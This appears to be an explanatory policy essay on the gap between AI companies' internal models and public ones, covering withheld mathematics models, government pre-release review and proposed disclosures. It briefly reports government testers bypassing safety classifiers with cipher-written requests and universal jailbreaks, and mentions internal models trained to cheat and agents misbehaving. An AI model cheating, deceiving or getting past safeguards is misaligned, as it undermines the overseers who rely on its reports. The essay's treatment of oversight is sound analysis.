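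| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 7 April, in part | None, but the similar Fable 5 on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | 9 June | 9 June | 9 June, interrupted from 12 June to 1 July |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of 2026 | 1 September 2026 | About 8 September | 8 September and 6 October | None by 29 November |
| The Claude version behind the Riemann proof | 15 November 2026 | 20 November | 20 November | None by early December |

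In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the company published the full solutions, so mathematicians could check them. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the model had worked without tools and within the contest's time limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the researcher Gary Marcus asked what each problem had cost to solve and how the model differed from earlier ones, and OpenAI did not say.

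Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began, and 105 days passed before the public could use a model of about the same strength. In between, everyone except the chosen partners saw only part of what the model could do, because Anthropic could describe software flaws that programmers had already fixed but presumably had to keep the rest secret.

OpenAI's 2026 model shows how far a public model can lag behind an internal one. On 8 September the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which went on sale that same month. The Next Web reported that OpenAI first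 described the result on a press call without publishing the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published proof supported a narrower claim than the announcement.

OpenAI also said in September that the model had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which. It published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains that these form 372 families, each built around one main result. It adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which works out to fewer than one published family for every ten problems.

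About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That leaves about 216 results for human experts to check. Within two days, OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, because outsiders can't judge a model from its successes alone.

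A company can also publicise a claim weeks before the public can check it. OpenAI publicised results on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, and gave the supporting material to a group of experts, who kept it secret for a month while they checked it. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that this left misleading claims unchallenged. Once the 1,147 pages were public, the post disputed OpenAI's description of one part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because that part leaves out the Higgs field. The post is one critic's quick reading, but nobody outside the group could have made this criticism a month earlier.

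The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved a partial result, that at least 67.2% of certain key values satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous 41.6%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof he had found with an internal version of Claude.

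The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the argument.

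So outsiders can be confident in the theorem but know much less about the model. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and the checked proof doesn't show how well Claude would have done without him. The timing of the announcement also depended on Anthropic. Alpöge found the proof on 15 November and asked the chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying there was "a constraint to respect", and says he rejected a cynical reading of the delay.

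Mathematical ability is also unusually easy to demonstrate, because a computer can check a proof without any information about the model that wrote it. A claim that a model can persuade voters or run an office can't be checked this way.

### What governments miss

Delaney and Acharya opened *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, with OpenAI's Olympiad model. They argued that while policymakers debated chatbots and deepfakes, the most important systems were inside company laboratories, where governments could not track what the systems could do or check how well companies protected them.

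They worried in particular that a foreign government could steal an internal model. The research organisation RAND had proposed five security levels for AI developers, with level 5 meant to stop the world's best attackers. Google said its practices for Gemini 2.5 were in line with level 2. They also worried that an internal model could be untrustworthy, either because someone had tampered with it or because training had taught it to cheat.

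Delaney and Acharya doubted that companies would fix this themselves, partly because some of the benefits of better security go to competitors. They recommended four kinds of government action:

- require companies to disclose information about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they secure them;
- extend CAISI's voluntary tests to earlier stages of development;
- share intelligence about attackers and help companies to defend against them;
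- use the time before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders prepare for the new capability.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to the fourth recommendation. But a buffer can't begin until someone outside the company learns about the capability, and in 2026 the companies still mostly decided when that happened.

### What public release normally feeds

Outside organisations benchmark a model by sending it thousands of questions. They can't do this with a withheld model unless its developer cooperates, so public rankings list only the best model on sale. A developer can publish its own scores, but these may come from a version that customers never get. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder.

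Forecasters extend the trends they see in public models. If a measured ability doubles every $D$ months and the visibility gap is $G$ months, the best internal model is ahead of the best public one by a factor of

$$2^{G/D}$$

Delaney and Acharya cited METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if the best public model were three months behind the best internal one, the internal model would handle tasks about 35% longer. If the length doubled every four months, the difference would be 68%.

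If the gap between the best internal models and the public ones stays the same, forecasts based on public models are late by a constant amount, which forecasters can correct for if they know the gap's length. A widening gap is worse because it looks like a slowdown. If the gap grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress that year and might conclude that AI is improving a quarter more slowly than it is.

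Hidden models don't explain every surprise. Before OpenAI's Olympiad result, prediction markets put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 at under 20%, on slightly stricter criteria. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The word "another" suggests that they already knew about Navier–Stokes. They had seen demonstrations from internal models and still expected less than happened. (One unlikely event doesn't prove that 10% was wrong, however.)

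Labour statistics measure what employers do with the tools they have. If nobody outside a laboratory can use a model, it changes few jobs elsewhere, so the statistics remain accurate about the present but don't show what will happen when the model or an equally capable one goes on sale. The closest available evidence is the developer's experience with its own staff. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive on average, but productivity gains among AI researchers are a poor guide to the gains accountants or nurses would see.

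Legislators also judge AI partly by using it. One who sees a public chatbot make a silly mistake may reasonably doubt a company's warnings about a model that nobody outside the company can try. That doubt may be healthy when the company has a product to promote, but the legislator cannot tell an honest warning from an advertisement.

### How governments learn without public access

AISI and CAISI test some models before release, with the developers' agreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their safety classifiers. Government testers found several ways past them, including harmful requests written in cipher and universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Officials can therefore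 learn things about a model that its customers don't know. But these tests covered safeguards for public products, so officials can learn little from them about what a model does with access to its developer's own systems.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day review before release. By July the government was asking companies to hold powerful models back from the market for a month while it checked them for national security risks. Semafor said this was slowing American developers. The delay lets the government examine models earlier but makes everyone else wait longer to see them.

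Tying the review to release also limits what officials see. If Mythos Preview had gone through a 30-day review just before its announcement, Anthropic's staff would already have been using it for 12 days when the review began. A model that stays internal for a year and then goes on sale would be in use for 11 months before officials saw it, and a model that never goes on sale wouldn't trigger the review. Delaney and Acharya's proposal for earlier testing would fix this only if companies had to tell CAISI when they had a model to test.

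Companies also brief officials directly, as OpenAI did when it wrote to a House committee about distillation in February. A briefing can be quick and include secrets, but the company picks the subject. OpenAI had more reason to tell Congress that rivals were copying its models than to volunteer that its own agents were misbehaving. Laws such as California's require some reports on internal use, but officials can't independently check those reports.

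### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use for important internal work, such as AI research or generating training data. The list covers these models even if they are also sold to the public, because a public model can do damage inside the company too. The table gives examples from the list's four categories and what a competitor might learn from each.

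| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Possible help to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, large advances over public models, share of internal computing power used by these models | Early notice of a new model, and a target to match |
| Usage | Types of task, how long models work without supervision, share of changes to training that a human expert reviews | Ideas for using models in training |
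| Safeguards | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for deception | Little, though attackers could learn where defences are weak |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to bad behaviour | Almost none |

Capability disclosures carry the most competitive risk. If a company reports a sudden rise in the computing power it devotes to internal models, competitors might infer that it is automating its research and hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only a rough summary, or telling regulators first and the public after a short delay. A delay of a few weeks makes the information less useful to rivals and does the public little harm, as long as nothing dangerous happens in the meantime.

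Whether disclosing how a company uses its models would help competitors depends on the level of detail. Many companies already say that their models write code and prepare data, so repeating this tells a competitor nothing new. Knowing exactly which step of training a model performs, and how, could help a competitor a great deal. Charnock and colleagues would share that information only with regulators or trusted evaluators. They would restrict the details of safeguards in the same way, mainly to keep them from attackers.

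They single out four questions as the most useful for the least risk. What bad behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond? How do its internal models differ from its public ones in important areas? What safeguards do the internal models have? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? A rival would learn much about the leader's progress only from the answer to the second question. That answer would also do the most to close the visibility gap, so it is hard to inform the public on this point without informing competitors too.

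Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic for internal models, because few people are in a position to discover that a report about them is false.

OpenAI's mathematics release gives some idea of what a company discloses voluntarily. An independent group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to name the model behind a result and publish the prompts. OpenAI consulted the group and published the number of problems attempted and the computing cost, but did not name the model or publish the prompts. The prompts might have helped a competitor get better results from its own model, but the name would not have helped anyone build anything, although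 it might have hinted at OpenAI's release plans.

### Warning the public and alerting rivals

Delaney and Acharya fear that secrecy will leave society unprepared. The opposing worry is that an announcement tells competitors what is possible and sends them after it. Both effects fit into one sum. As before, a follower would match a withheld model on its own in month $I$. Let $a$ be the month in which the developer announces the capability, and $b$ the number of months by which the announcement speeds the follower up. The public then has

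$$\text{warning} = I - b - a$$

months to prepare before a second company has the capability. Suppose $I$ is 9. If the developer announces the capability in month 1 and this speeds the follower up by two months, the public gets six months' warning. If the developer says nothing, the follower takes the full nine months, but the public gets no warning. Announcing a month earlier therefore helps the public unless it brings the follower forward by more than a month. The developer sees it differently, because it loses two months of its lead either way.

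The best evidence on $b$ comes from the Navier–Stokes contest. Sam Altman said OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and got its result. Even unofficial news of a capability can evidently prompt a rival to act very quickly.

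But OpenAI already had a model strong enough to do the work, and the rumour only changed what the company used it for. A competitor without such a model would still have to train one, which takes months, so a public announcement would probably speed up such a company much less than the Navier–Stokes story suggests. The story also weakens the case for secrecy, because if rumours reach competitors anyway, secrecy mainly keeps the news from people without contacts in the industry.

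However, merely claiming that a model has some capability does little to prepare anyone. A hospital told only that some model is very good at hacking doesn't know which of its systems to repair. It needs a list of flaws, or a supplier with access to the model. The most useful arrangement would give those details to defenders and government testers, and tell the public briefly what has changed and in which field. Rivals would learn that the capability exists, but they wouldn't get the method or the model's answers.

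Published demonstrations give rivals some answers. OpenAI released its manuscripts under an open-source licence, with summaries of some of the model's reasoning, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Anyone can train on them. But 722 papers are very little text compared with the millions of exchanges that distillers have collected from Claude, and rivals can't choose which questions the model answers.

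Mathematicians have had the clearest chance to act on a warning. After OpenAI's September announcement, leading mathematicians formed the advisory group with some help from the company, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The group published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the 722 manuscripts appeared. Among other things, it asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. Fifty-two days later, Alpöge published the Riemann proof he had found with a model nobody outside Anthropic could use.
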